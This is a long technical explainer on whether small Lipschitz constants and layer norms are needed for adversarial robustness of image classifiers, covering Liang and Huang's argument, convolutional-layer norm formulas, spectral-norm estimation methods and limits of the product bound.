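# Are small Lipschitz constants and small layer norms necessary for adversarial robustness in neural networks?

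## Adversarial examples, Lipschitz constants and the argument for keeping them small

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for tiny changes to photographs that would make AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, replace a correct label with a wrong one of their choosing. Changes averaging about 0.0065 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1 made the network label a set of unrelated pictures as ostriches.

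One explanation for adversarial examples is that the network's output changes too fast as its input changes. The Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change, measures this. Many researchers concluded that a robust network needs a small Lipschitz constant, and that the way to get one is to keep the norm of every layer small. "Layer norm" here means an operator norm, the most that a layer's linear map can stretch an input, and not layer normalisation, which rescales activations inside a network. The idea is still central to the field. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, call Lipschitz continuity "a fundamental principle for building and analyzing trustworthy neural networks".

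### Attacks and how to score them

The attack radius, ε, is the largest change an attacker may make to an input, measured in a stated norm. In an ordinary digital image, where pixel values run from 0 to 255, an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to 8. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, note that ℓ∞ attacks make small changes everywhere, ℓ1 attacks concentrate on a few pixels or, at the extreme, just one, and ℓ2 attacks fall in between.

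Attackers usually find the change by following the gradient of the network's loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step:

x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss)

With ε = 0.007, about the smallest change that an 8-bit image can record, this attack altered the label that the GoogLeNet classifier gave to a photograph. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a stronger version that takes many smaller steps and, after each one, pulls the result back inside the attack radius.

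Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a network classifies correctly under every change within the attack radius. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong and Rice (2020) trained a network with 45% robust accuracy against PGD at ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. That figure can overestimate the true robust accuracy, because PGD may fail to find a change that causes an error. Certified accuracy is the share of inputs for which someone has proved that no change within the radius alters the network's correct answer, so it can never exceed robust accuracy. If a proof covers 300 of 1,000 test images, certified accuracy is 30%, even if the network is also robust on some of the other 700.

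A classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit, and picks the class with the highest one. The margin is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit. If a picture of a cat gets 7 for "cat", 4 for "dog" and 1 for "ship", the margin is 3, and an attack has to reduce it to zero or below to change the answer.

Adversarial training means attacking the network while it trains and making it learn from the altered inputs. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.25, error on adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) put the method into the form most researchers now use, a "saddle point" problem. The attacker picks the change to the input that maximises the loss, and training finds the weights that minimise this worst-case loss, with no limit on the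 norm of any layer.

### Lipschitz constants and layer norms

A function f has Lipschitz constant L if L is the smallest number for which

‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ L · ‖x₁ − x₂‖

holds for every pair of inputs. This is the global constant. A local constant uses the same ratio but takes both inputs from a stated region, usually a small ball around a data point. The two can be far apart. Take a function of one variable that equals 0 up to x = 0.49, climbs in a straight line, and equals 1 from x = 0.51 onward. Its global constant is 50, the slope of the climb. Its local constant within 0.1 of x = 0.2 is zero, because the function is flat there.

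The Lipschitz constant of a linear layer with matrix W is the operator norm of W, which depends on how length is measured. The ℓ1 norm is the largest column sum of absolute values, the ℓ∞ norm is the largest row sum of absolute values, and the spectral (ℓ2) norm is the largest singular value. For example, the matrix with rows (1, −2) and (0, 3) has ℓ1 norm 5, ℓ∞ norm 3 and spectral norm about 3.65. A convolutional layer is also a linear map, apart from its bias, so it has these norms too, but computing them from its kernel takes more work.

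If one layer stretches distances by at most a factor of 3 and the next by at most 2, the two in sequence stretch them by at most 6. ReLU, the common activation that replaces negative numbers with zero, has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so it doesn't increase this bound. The product of all the layer norms, called the product bound, is therefore an upper bound on the global Lipschitz constant of a plain ReLU network.

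### The argument and its reverse

Liang and Huang (2020), in *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness*, reconstruct the reasoning that anyone must accept in order to conclude that large norms are harmful:

1. Large layer norms give the network a large global Lipschitz constant.
2. A large global constant gives it a large local constant in the neighbourhood of the data.
3. With a large local constant, the output changes so sharply around a data point that a small perturbation flips the prediction.
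4. Flipped predictions lower robust accuracy.

Liang and Huang reject the first two inferences. Layers can interact so that the whole network stretches inputs far less than the layers' individual norms suggest, and a function can be steep somewhere without being steep near any data point, like the ramp above. A large local constant doesn't guarantee a flipped prediction either. It measures the steepest change in the ball, which may raise the correct logit, and a wide margin can keep the prediction unchanged even where the function is quite steep.

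Measurements on small networks fit this looser picture. Tholeti and Kalyani (2022), in *The robust way to stack and bag*, estimated average local Lipschitz constants for several MNIST classifiers and then attacked them with PGD. Of the fully connected networks, the two-layer one had a local constant of 24.23 and kept 12.8% accuracy under attack, while the five-layer one had a lower constant, 12.45, and kept 48.35%. But a two-layer convolutional network with a constant of 13.475, close to that of the five-layer network, kept only 28.8%. Six base networks are too few for a firm conclusion, and these also differ in depth and type, but the local constant alone clearly doesn't determine accuracy under attack.

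The argument convinced people partly because it is nearly right for linear models. Goodfellow and colleagues consider a single score w·x. An attacker with ℓ∞ radius ε does best by adding ε · sign(w), which moves the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With 3,072 inputs (one CIFAR-10 image), an average absolute weight of 0.1 and ε = 8/255, the score moves by about 9.6, although no pixel has visibly changed. The sum of absolute weights is the layer's ℓ∞ norm. It is also the global Lipschitz constant and the local constant at every point, because a linear function is equally steep everywhere. The first two inferences therefore hold exactly, and only the size of the margin remains open. The steepness of a deep network can vary from point to point. As Goodfellow and colleagues observe, a deep network can stay constant near each training point and still give different points different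 outputs, which a shallow linear model cannot do.

The other source of conviction is the reverse argument, which is valid. For a ReLU network,

local constant ≤ global constant ≤ product of layer norms

and within the attack radius the output can move by at most the local constant times ε. Make the layer norms small enough and everything to the left has to be small as well. The output barely moves, and the prediction stays put so long as the margin is larger than the movement allows.

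None of this supports the original argument, because the inequalities give only upper bounds on the local and global constants. They show that small norms imply stability, but it doesn't follow that large norms imply instability. For example, the inequalities allow a network to have a product bound of 1,000, a global constant of 20 and local constants that are all 0.1. To show that large norms make predictions fragile, one would need a lower bound guaranteeing that the local constant is at least a certain fraction of the product, and no such bound holds for networks in general.

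Small layer norms guarantee a small Lipschitz constant, but reducing the norms only guarantees a smaller upper bound on it. If a training method cuts the product bound from a million to a hundred thousand, the true constant may have fallen, stayed the same, or even risen. At typical attack radii, a bound of a hundred thousand guarantees no robustness unless the margins are enormous.

### Sufficient, necessary or useful

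Writers on this subject often run together claims that need quite different evidence.

Small Lipschitz constants are provably *sufficient* for robustness if they are small compared with the margin. A small constant alone is not enough, because dividing the last layer's weights and bias by ten makes the Lipschitz constant and every margin ten times smaller without changing how the network classifies any input, adversarial or not.

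If small constants are *necessary* for robustness, every robust network has them, so a single robust network with a large constant would refute the claim. The claim's strength depends on whether it is about layer norms, the global constant or local constants near the data. It may well be false for the first two while something close to it is true for local constants. Adversarially trained networks are an obvious place to look for counterexamples, because their robustness doesn't come from a limit on norms.

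Whether it is *useful* to keep constants small during training is an empirical question, and the answer may depend on the method, the architecture and the attack radius. Knowing that a small constant is sufficient for stability doesn't answer it. A network that gives the same logits to every input has a Lipschitz constant of zero and is perfectly stable, but it is correct only on inputs from the one class it always predicts. Less extreme limits can also prevent a good fit. Liang and Huang give the example of fitting 1/x between 0.5 and 1, where the slope gets as steep as 4, so no function with Lipschitz constant 1 can fit it well. A penalty on norms could also help in practice without being necessary, if it steered training towards networks that are flat around the data.

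Liang and Huang conclude that enforcing small norms "may be neither necessary nor effective". This conclusion does not address whether small norms are sufficient for robustness.

### The idea from 2013 to 2018

Szegedy and colleagues, who named adversarial examples, also proposed bounding a network's Lipschitz constant layer by layer. They showed that a rectified layer stretches distances by at most a factor equal to the spectral norm of its weights and that max-pooling doesn't stretch them at all, then multiplied the layers' constants to bound the whole network. For AlexNet, they listed bounds of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional layers and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the fully connected ones. The product is about 790,000, excluding the contrast-normalisation layers, which have constants of their own.

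They warned that "large bounds do not automatically translate into existence of adversarial examples", and added that small bounds do rule such examples out, though they did not state the margin this requires. They then suggested penalising each layer's bound during training, hoping this would improve generalisation. Liang and Huang cite their paper among the sources of the prevailing belief, which is fair for the claim that small norms help but would be unfair for any claim that robust networks need them.

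A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues found an early reason for caution when they compared adversarial training with ℓ1 weight decay, which penalizes the sum of absolute weights. The two are similar in logistic regression, but adversarial training subtracts its penalty from the margin, inside the loss, so the penalty's effect fades once the model is confident enough, while weight decay keeps penalizing the weights however large the margin is. They argued that in deep networks weight decay also overestimates the damage an attacker can do, because it treats all the outputs as though one perturbation could push each of them in its worst direction at once.

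Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, turned the 2013 suggestion into a working training method. Their starting point was an inequality: the average loss under attack is at most the ordinary loss plus λ · Λ · ε, where λ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss function and Λ that of the network. Since Λ can grow exponentially with depth, they aimed to hold each hidden layer's constant to 1 or less. After each training update, a second small update,

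W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW,

nudges the rows of the weight matrix towards being orthogonal and of unit length, which keeps the singular values near 1. Where a residual network adds its branches together, a Parseval network takes a weighted average, so that the sum can't inflate the constant. Cisse and colleagues reported better accuracy than ordinary networks in most of their comparisons under single-step attacks. Their inequality, though, is another upper bound. It shows that a small Λ limits the harm, and gives no reason to think that a large Λ causes any.

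Hein and Andriushchenko said this explicitly within weeks, writing that a small global constant for every logit implies a good guarantee, "but the converse does not hold". They described the ideal robust classifier as roughly constant over large regions, with sharp transitions between classes. The transitions alone then determine its global constant, though ideally no data lie there. They replaced the global constant with a local one for the difference between two classes' logits, since that difference determines the prediction. In their experiments, the local bounds were up to eight times smaller than the global ones, and the guarantees were correspondingly stronger.

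By 2018 researchers were using both local and global Lipschitz constants to assess how large a perturbation a network could withstand. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) used extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to estimate local constants from samples. The aim was to estimate the minimum adversarial distortion, the size of the smallest change that fools the classifier on a given input. In *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) used the relation between Lipschitz constants and margins to compute a lower bound on the perturbation needed to fool a network. The bound took little enough computation to use on large models, and they trained networks to enlarge the region around each data point where it guarantees that the prediction won't change.

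## How the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms of a convolutional layer are computed

Computing the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms of a fully connected layer takes one pass over its weight matrix. A convolutional layer also has a matrix, but it is usually far too big to write out. For example, a layer with 3×3 kernels, 256 input channels and 512 output channels has about 1.2 million weights. On a 32×32 image, with enough padding to preserve the image size, its matrix has 524,288 rows and 262,144 columns and would take up about 550 gigabytes in single precision. Almost every entry is zero, and the rest are copies of the same 1.2 million weights. Liang and Huang worked out which weights occur together in a row or a column, so both norms can be computed directly from the kernel.

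### What the rows and columns contain

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across its input. At each position, it multiplies every weight by the pixel underneath and adds up the products. The stride is the number of pixels the kernel moves at each step, and padding is a border of extra pixels, usually zeros, around the image. Inputs have several channels, such as red, green and blue, and each output channel has its own set of weights, with one grid for each input channel.

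A convolutional layer is a linear map plus a bias, so we can flatten the input image into a vector x and write the layer as Mx + b for some matrix M. The bias b cancels when we subtract one output from another, so the norm of the layer is the norm of M. We leave the padding out of x because it is always zero and an attacker cannot change it.

A one-dimensional case shows the pattern. Take a kernel (a, b, c), five pixels, no padding and stride 1:

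```
a  b  c  0  0
0  a  b  c  0
0  0  a  b  c
```

Each row produces one output value and contains the whole kernel. Each column belongs to one pixel and contains the weights that touch it at some stop. The middle pixel meets all three weights, while the pixels at the ends meet only one each. Stride 2 removes the middle row:

```
a  b  c  0  0
0  0  a  b  c
```

The rows still contain the whole kernel, so the ℓ∞ norm is |a| + |b| + |c| as before. But the middle pixel is now multiplied only by a and c, and its neighbours only by b, so the ℓ1 norm drops to the larger of |a| + |c| and |b|.

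With several channels, a row contains the weights of one output channel across all the input channels, and a column contains weights from one input channel across all the output channels.

### Theorem 1 and its proof

Write K[i, j, k, t] for the weight that connects input channel j to output channel i at row k and column t of the kernel. Liang and Huang's Theorem 1 gives

ℓ∞ norm = max over i of Σⱼ Σₖ Σₜ |K[i, j, k, t]|

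ℓ1 norm = max over j and A of Σ₍ₖ,ₜ₎∈A Σᵢ |K[i, j, k, t]|

where A runs over the groups of kernel positions that can touch the same pixel.

The ℓ∞ formula is easier to prove. Each row of the layer's matrix contains at most the weights of one output channel. A row is missing some of these weights if the kernel overlaps the padding, but it has all of them if the kernel lies entirely on real pixels. As long as this happens in at least one position, the largest absolute row sum equals the largest sum of absolute weights over one output channel. Stride doesn't affect this, because it only changes where the kernel is applied.

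To compute the ℓ1 norm, we need to know which weights can share a column, and Lemma 1 of the paper gives the conditions. If kernel row k covers a pixel at one position of the kernel and row k′ covers the same pixel at another, the kernel has moved k − k′ pixels vertically between the two positions, so k − k′ must be a multiple of the vertical stride. It also can't exceed the total distance the kernel moves, which is the image height plus twice the padding minus the kernel height. The same conditions apply horizontally. When the image is much larger than the kernel, the distance condition always holds, so the stride alone determines which weights can share a column.

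The lemma then makes two claims:

- The nonzero entries of any column all come from a single group, so no column sum exceeds the formula.
- For every group and every input channel, some column contains the whole group, so a column attains the maximum.

Liang and Huang prove the second claim by construction. They place the kernel where it doesn't overlap the top or left padding and pick the pixel under a suitable member of the group. They then show that legal moves of the kernel can bring the group's first and last members onto that pixel. All the members in between reach it too.

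The theorem assumes zero padding and an image that is large enough. Let c be the smallest positive integer for which c strides are at least as long as the padding is wide. After c strides the kernel has cleared the padding at the top, and it must still fit on real pixels:

kernel height + c · stride − padding ≤ image height

and likewise for the width. A 3×3 kernel with stride 1 and padding 1 needs an image at least 3 pixels high and wide, and without padding it needs 4.

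Liang and Huang say that most convolutional layers in practice meet this condition, but some layers in common networks don't. The standard VGG-11 halves the image four times before its last two convolutions, so with a 32×32 input their 3×3 kernels are applied to maps of only 2×2. In such cases the formulas give upper bounds instead of exact values, because a row still can't contain more than one output channel's weights, nor a column more than one group.

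Many networks follow each convolution with batch normalisation, which in a trained network multiplies each channel by a fixed factor γᵢ/σᵢ and adds a constant. The ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms of batch normalisation all equal the largest |γᵢ/σᵢ|. We can compute the exact ℓ∞ norm of the two layers together by multiplying each output channel's sum of absolute weights by its |γᵢ/σᵢ| and taking the maximum. The result is never larger than the product of the two layers' ℓ∞ norms.

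### A worked example

Take one input channel, one output channel, a 3×3 kernel of ones and a 32×32 image without padding.

With stride 1, the output is 30×30. Each output value is the sum of nine pixels, so the ℓ∞ norm is 9. A pixel away from the border contributes to nine outputs, so the ℓ1 norm is also 9.

With stride 2, the output is 15×15. Rows 1 and 3 of the kernel can touch the same input pixel, but row 2 can't share a pixel with either of them. The same is true of the columns. The nine kernel positions therefore split into four groups: the four corners, the two above and below the centre, the two to its left and right, and the centre itself. The largest group sum is 4, so the ℓ1 norm is 4, while the ℓ∞ norm stays at 9. A formula that ignored the stride would give 9 for both. Liang and Huang criticise an earlier analysis by Gouk and colleagues (2018) for leaving out stride and padding.

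These two norms also limit the spectral norm:

‖M‖₂ ≤ √(‖M‖₁ · ‖M‖∞)

This bound holds because ‖M‖₂² is the largest eigenvalue of MᵀM, and no eigenvalue of a matrix exceeds the matrix's ℓ1 norm in absolute value. The ℓ1 norm of MᵀM is at most ‖Mᵀ‖₁ · ‖M‖₁, which equals ‖M‖∞ · ‖M‖₁, so ‖M‖₂ is at most √(‖M‖₁ · ‖M‖∞). In the example, the bound is 9 for stride 1 and √(4 · 9) = 6 for stride 2.

Theorem 1 has a spectral bound of its own, and it is much worse:

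‖M‖₂ ≤ √(number of output positions × sum of squared weights)

This gives √(900 · 9) = 90 for stride 1 and √(225 · 9) = 45 for stride 2. The right-hand side bounds the Frobenius norm, which depends on all the singular values, while the spectral norm is only the largest. The bound therefore grows with the image. At 224×224 and stride 1 it would be 666, although the spectral norm never exceeds 9. Liang and Huang remark that the bound can be exact, but without padding that requires a rank-one matrix, which a nonzero kernel applied at more than one position never produces.

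We can work out the true spectral norms here because the two-dimensional sum is a one-dimensional sum along the rows followed by another along the columns. The norm is 3 + 2cos(π/16), or about 4.96, with stride 2 and about 8.94 with stride 1.

### Computing the spectral norm

The spectral norm of a general kernel has no comparable formula, because a singular value depends on all the weights jointly, including their signs. Liang and Huang compared their formulas with two existing methods.

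Power iteration starts from a random image, applies M and then its transpose, rescales the result, and repeats until the image converges to the direction that M stretches most. Virmaux and Scaman (2018) used backpropagation to apply the transpose, so they did not have to build M. The Fourier method of Sedghi, Gupta and Long (2019) assumes stride 1 and circular padding, in which the kernel wraps round to the opposite edge of the image. Under these assumptions, a Fourier transform breaks M into one small matrix for each pixel position. For the layer with 256 input and 512 output channels on a 32×32 image, this gives 1,024 matrices of size 512×256, and the largest singular value among them is the largest singular value of M.

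Liang and Huang's timings, in seconds for 100 runs on a graphics card, with an input the size of a CIFAR-10 image:

| Kernel | Channels in → out | Power iteration (ℓ2) | Fourier (ℓ2) | ℓ1 formula | ℓ∞ formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 32 → 32 | 26.5 | 5.75 | 0.0061 | 0.0058 |
| 3×3 | 128 → 256 | 29.0 | 98.0 | 0.0058 | 0.0056 |
| 3×3 | 256 → 512 | 59.4 | 490 | 0.0117 | 0.0090 |
| 5×5 | 512 → 256 | 255 | 523 | 0.0239 | 0.0180 |

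The reported speed-up of up to 14,000 times matches the comparison with power iteration in the last row. The largest ratio against the Fourier method is above 50,000. The formulas are faster because they add up absolute values, which takes less computation than finding a singular value, so the table mostly reflects the difference between two kinds of norm.

Spectral methods have also become much faster since. An old shortcut, reshaping the kernel into a matrix and taking its spectral norm, is quick but can underestimate the layer's norm. The kernel of ones becomes a row of nine ones with norm 3, a third of the true value at stride 1. *Fantastic Four* (2019), by Singla and Feizi, instead reshapes the kernel in four ways, takes the smallest of the four norms and multiplies it by the square root of the number of kernel positions (3 for a 3×3 kernel). This gives an upper bound for circular padding.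 *Asymptotic Singular Value Distribution of Linear Convolutional Layers* (2020), by Yi, extended this bound to zero padding.

*Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues, 2023) keeps the Fourier step but replaces the slow singular value computation with Gram iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a matrix by its own transpose. Each step squares every singular value, so the largest soon far exceeds the others. Taking the Frobenius norm of the result and then the corresponding root gives an estimate of the largest singular value that is never too low. In tests on random 2,000×1,000 matrices, Gram iteration converged within 15 steps every time, while power iteration sometimes needed 5,000.

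For all the convolutional layers of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, Gram iteration took 0.039 seconds, compared with 0.71 for power iteration and 185 for the Fourier method. At Liang and Huang's speeds, computing the ℓ∞ norms of a network with about 20 such layers would take roughly 0.002 seconds. The hardware differs, so the comparison is loose, but the gap between Gram iteration and computing the ℓ∞ norms now looks closer to a factor of 20 than 50,000.

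Another weakness of power iteration is that it approaches the norm from below. If we stop early, we get an underestimate, and a robustness guarantee built on it would be invalid. Overestimates keep the guarantee valid, but they multiply across layers. When Delattre and colleagues multiplied the layer bounds of ResNet-18, Gram iteration gave 1.47 times the product from power iteration, the *Fantastic Four* bound gave 88 times, and a very fast bound by Araujo and colleagues (2021) gave about 30 billion times.

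Most real layers use zero padding, for which the Fourier decomposition is not exact. *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen, 2024) adapts Gram iteration to zero padding by convolving the kernel with itself. This gives the kernel of MᵀM, whose norm is then bounded by the same kind of absolute sum as in Theorem 1. For example, the one-dimensional kernel (1, 1, −1) with stride 1 has absolute weights that sum to 3, so the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms are both 3 and the spectral norm is at most 3. Convolving the kernel with its mirror image gives (−1, 0, 3, 0, −1), whose absolute sum is 5, so the spectral norm is at most √5, or about 2.24. One step is enough here, since the true norm approaches √5 as the input gets longer. The bound improves because terms of opposite sign cancel in the convolution, while a plain absolute sum ignores signs.

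The same paper gives a factor that turns the estimate for circular padding into a guaranteed bound for zero padding. For a 3×3 kernel on a 32×32 image, this factor increases the estimate by less than 4% at Gram iterate 3.

Grishina, Gorbunov and Rakhuba (2024), in *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers*, removed the image size from the calculation. They treat the kernel as a four-dimensional array and define its tensor norm ‖K‖σ as the largest value it can produce when multiplied by one unit vector along each dimension. For an h×w kernel with stride 1,

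‖K‖σ ≤ ‖M‖₂ ≤ √(hw) · ‖K‖σ

so for a 3×3 kernel the upper bound is at most three times too large. In practice it does much better. On the layers of a trained ResNet-18 the overestimate ranged from nothing at all, for 1×1 kernels, to 82% in the first layer, and for most layers it was below 15%. For strided layers Grishina and colleagues first rearrange the kernel into an equivalent one with stride 1 and more channels.

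The kernel of ones shows how far apart these methods can be:

| | Stride 1 | Stride 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True spectral norm | 8.94 | 4.96 |
| Tensor norm bound | 9 | 5.24 |
| √(ℓ1 norm · ℓ∞ norm) | 9 | 6 |
| *Fantastic Four* bound | 9 | 9 |
| Spectral bound in Theorem 1 | 90 | 45 |
| Reshaped kernel (not a bound) | 3 | 3 |

Both newer approaches have since been used outside robustness. *Tensorion* (2026) builds a training algorithm on the tensor norm. *Muon Is Theoretically Wrong For Convolutions, But Empirically Effective* (2026) uses a bound from Delattre and colleagues to reduce a convolution's spectral norm to 1 before an orthogonalisation step, which is not guaranteed to converge otherwise.

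### Are the norms equivalent?

Liang and Huang say that their formulas have "the same functionalities" as methods for the spectral norm, because matrix norms are equivalent. For a matrix with m rows and n columns,

‖M‖₁/√m ≤ ‖M‖₂ ≤ √n · ‖M‖₁

‖M‖∞/√n ≤ ‖M‖₂ ≤ √m · ‖M‖∞

These inequalities are correct, and mathematicians call two norms "equivalent" when each is at most a constant times the other. If a sequence of matrices shrinks to zero in one norm, it does so in all of them. But the constants are large for a convolution. In the layer with 256 input and 512 output channels on a 32×32 image, √m is 724 and √n is 512, so if the ℓ1 norm is 1, the inequalities only restrict the spectral norm to between 0.0014 and 512.

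Most entries of M are zero, which narrows the range considerably. In this layer, each row has at most 2,304 nonzero entries and each column at most 4,608. The absolute sum of a column with 4,608 nonzero entries is at most √4,608 times its Euclidean length, which can't exceed the spectral norm. The ℓ1 norm is therefore at most 68 times the spectral norm, and by the same reasoning the ℓ∞ norm is at most 48 times the spectral norm. So √(‖M‖₁ · ‖M‖∞) overestimates the spectral norm by a factor of at most 57, whatever the image size. This bound is far tighter than the general inequalities, but much looser than the factor of 3 for the tensor norm.

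Errors of this size do occur. Grishina and colleagues filled a 3×3 kernel with 512 input and 512 output channels with standard normal random numbers and measured a spectral norm of 135.6. Each output channel has 4,608 weights with an average absolute value of about 0.8, so the ℓ∞ norm must be around 3,700, about 27 times the spectral norm. For the kernel of ones with stride 1, the two norms are nearly equal. The ratio depends on how the weights are arranged, so we can't treat it as a constant that cancels when we compare two layers.

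The ℓ∞ norm and the spectral norm can rank two layers in opposite orders. The kernel (1, 1, 1) has an ℓ∞ norm of 3 and, on a long input, a spectral norm close to 3. The kernel (1.2, 1.2, −1.2) has a larger ℓ∞ norm, 3.6, but a smaller spectral norm, at most 2.68.

Liang and Huang also trained a ResNet with singular value clipping, which holds the spectral norms at a fixed limit. The ℓ1 norms stayed nearly constant too, and they infer a strong correlation between the two. But a correlation can only be measured if both quantities vary, and clipping kept the spectral norms fixed. The result is consistent with the norms moving together within one network as it trains, but it is little evidence that they agree across networks trained in different ways, whose weights may line up differently.

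### Which norm fits which attack

The right norm to use is the one that measures the size of the attack. Under an ℓ∞ attack of radius ε, no output of a layer can change by more than ε times the layer's ℓ∞ norm. In the example with the kernel of ones, adding ε to every pixel raises every output by 9ε at either stride. An ℓ1 attack of radius ε can change a single pixel by ε, and the largest total change in the outputs is ε times the layer's ℓ1 norm. In the example, this is 9ε at stride 1 and 4ε at stride 2, because at stride 2 a pixel affects at most four outputs. For ℓ2 attacks, the spectral norm bounds the ℓ2 change in the outputs in the same way.

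A bound computed in a different norm from the attack's is still valid, but weak. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a perturbation with an ℓ∞ norm of 8/255 can have an ℓ2 norm of up to √3,072 · 8/255, or about 1.74. A bound based on spectral norms must therefore cover every perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of up to 1.74, including those concentrated in a few pixels that far exceed the ℓ∞ limit.

Input and output changes can be measured in different norms. Luo and colleagues define a constant K₍p→q₎ for a function whose input changes are measured in the ℓp norm and output changes in the ℓq norm. In a deep network, the norm can change from layer to layer, as long as each layer's input norm matches the previous layer's output norm. The ordinary product bound uses one norm throughout, so a product of ℓ∞ norms covers ℓ∞ attacks directly.

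Liang and Huang pair ℓ∞ norms with ℓ∞ attacks when they measure adversarially trained networks. They also test singular value clipping against ℓ∞ attacks, but this penalty limits the spectral norm. It bounds the ℓ∞ norm only loosely, through the conversions above, so a layer with a spectral norm of 1 can still have an ℓ∞ norm in the tens.

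## Why large layer norms need not give a network a large Lipschitz constant

The argument against large layer norms first infers from them that the network has a large global Lipschitz constant. This inference is unreliable because the product of the layer norms is only an upper bound on that constant, and it is often far too high. The derivation of the bound shows where the excess comes from.

### Deriving the product bound

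As long as no ReLU unit switches between active (passing its input on) and inactive (outputting zero), the whole network is a linear map plus a constant. For a network with three layers, the matrix of this map at the input x is

J(x) = W₃ · D₂(x) · W₂ · D₁(x) · W₁

where W₁, W₂ and W₃ are the layers' matrices, and D₁(x) and D₂(x) are diagonal matrices with a 1 for every active unit and a 0 for every inactive one. The global Lipschitz constant is the largest norm that J(x) reaches at any input.

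The norm of a product of matrices is at most the product of their norms. D₁(x) and D₂(x) have norms of at most 1, because all they do is delete entries. So at every input

‖J(x)‖ ≤ ‖W₃‖ · ‖W₂‖ · ‖W₁‖

Both steps can make the bound much larger than the true constant. The direction that one layer stretches most may not be the direction the next layer stretches most. Suppose the first layer multiplies its two inputs by 10 and 0.1, and the second multiplies them by 0.1 and 10. Each layer has norm 10, whichever norm we use, so the product bound is 100. But together the two layers multiply each input by 1, so the true constant is 1.

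The second loss comes from ignoring which units are active. The function |x| shows both losses in a network with two hidden units:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The first layer is the column (1, −1), with ℓ∞ norm 1, and the second is the row (1, 1), with ℓ∞ norm 2. The product bound is therefore 2, although |x| has Lipschitz constant 1. To move the output by 2, a change of 1 in x would have to raise both hidden units by 1, but any change that raises one unit lowers the other or leaves it at zero. The ℓ1 and spectral norms also give a bound of 2, as 2 · 1 and √2 · √2 respectively.

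### What a low product bound rules out

Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, proved that no ReLU network can compute |x| with a smaller product of layer norms when those are ℓ∞ norms. Their proof uses a measure of how much a function's slope varies, which they call intrinsic variability. For a function of one variable, it is the sum of the sizes of all the changes in slope from −∞ to ∞, plus the absolute slope at each end. The slope of |x| changes by 2 at zero and has absolute value 1 at both ends, so its intrinsic variability is 4.

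Now follow a straight line through the input space, along which no input changes faster than at rate 1, and watch the variability grow from layer to layer:

- Each input has a constant slope of at most 1 along the line, so its variability is at most 2.
- A linear layer forms weighted sums. The variability of a weighted sum is at most the sum of the separate variabilities, each multiplied by its absolute weight. A layer therefore multiplies the largest variability by at most its largest absolute row sum, which is its ℓ∞ norm.
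- ReLU never increases the variability. Suppose a function goes below zero with slope −a and comes back up with slope b. Its slope has to change by at least a + b on the way. ReLU replaces the dip with a flat stretch, and the slope then goes from −a to 0 to b, a total change of exactly a + b. If the function never comes back up, the change from −a to 0 is no larger than the changes and the end slope that it replaces.

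A network whose ℓ∞ norms multiply to k therefore has a variability of at most 2k along any such line. Since |x| has a variability of 4, a network that computes |x| must have a k of at least 2, however many layers and units it has.

If we limit the product of the layer norms to 1, the steepest V-shaped function that a ReLU network can compute is ½|x|. Functions with more turns need a larger product. A zigzag with slopes of 1 and −1 and nine turns has variability 20, so it needs a product of at least 10, although its Lipschitz constant is only 1. The function sin(x) has infinitely many turns, and Huster and colleagues note that no finite product is enough to approximate it arbitrarily well over the whole real line.

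These limits also matter for functions learned from data. Huster and colleagues trained two-layer networks on MNIST while penalising a tighter bound, which is calculated from both layers together using the worst combination of active and inactive units. For the |x| network, this bound is exactly the true value of 1. Along one line through the input space, the trained network's variability was more than twice its tighter bound, so no network with an ℓ∞ product as small as that bound could have computed the same function. When they penalised the product itself, stronger penalties reduced accuracy on unaltered images and eventually stopped enlarging the radius for which they could prove robustness.

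The tighter bound can also be too large. The function ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(−x) rises with slope 1, stays flat between 0 and 1, and then rises with slope 1 again, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. The bound is 2 because the worst-case combination includes both units, even though they are never active together.

*Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) gives a corresponding result for spectral norms. Suppose every layer of a network has a spectral norm of at most 1, and each activation is monotonic, acts on one unit at a time and has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. If the network's gradient has length 1 almost everywhere, the network computes a linear function, so it can't compute |x|. No layer can lengthen the gradient as it passes back through the network, so every layer must preserve its length. ReLU does this only if every unit that affects the output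 is active, and if that holds everywhere, the network never switches between linear pieces.

The theorem doesn't determine how far above 1 the spectral product must be, but we can calculate a lower bound for two-layer networks. The active units must give a slope of 1 far to the right, and a different set must give a slope of −1 far to the left. If we multiply each unit's incoming weight by its outgoing weight, the absolute values of these products must therefore add up to at least 2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of the two spectral norms is at least this sum, so it is also at least 2.

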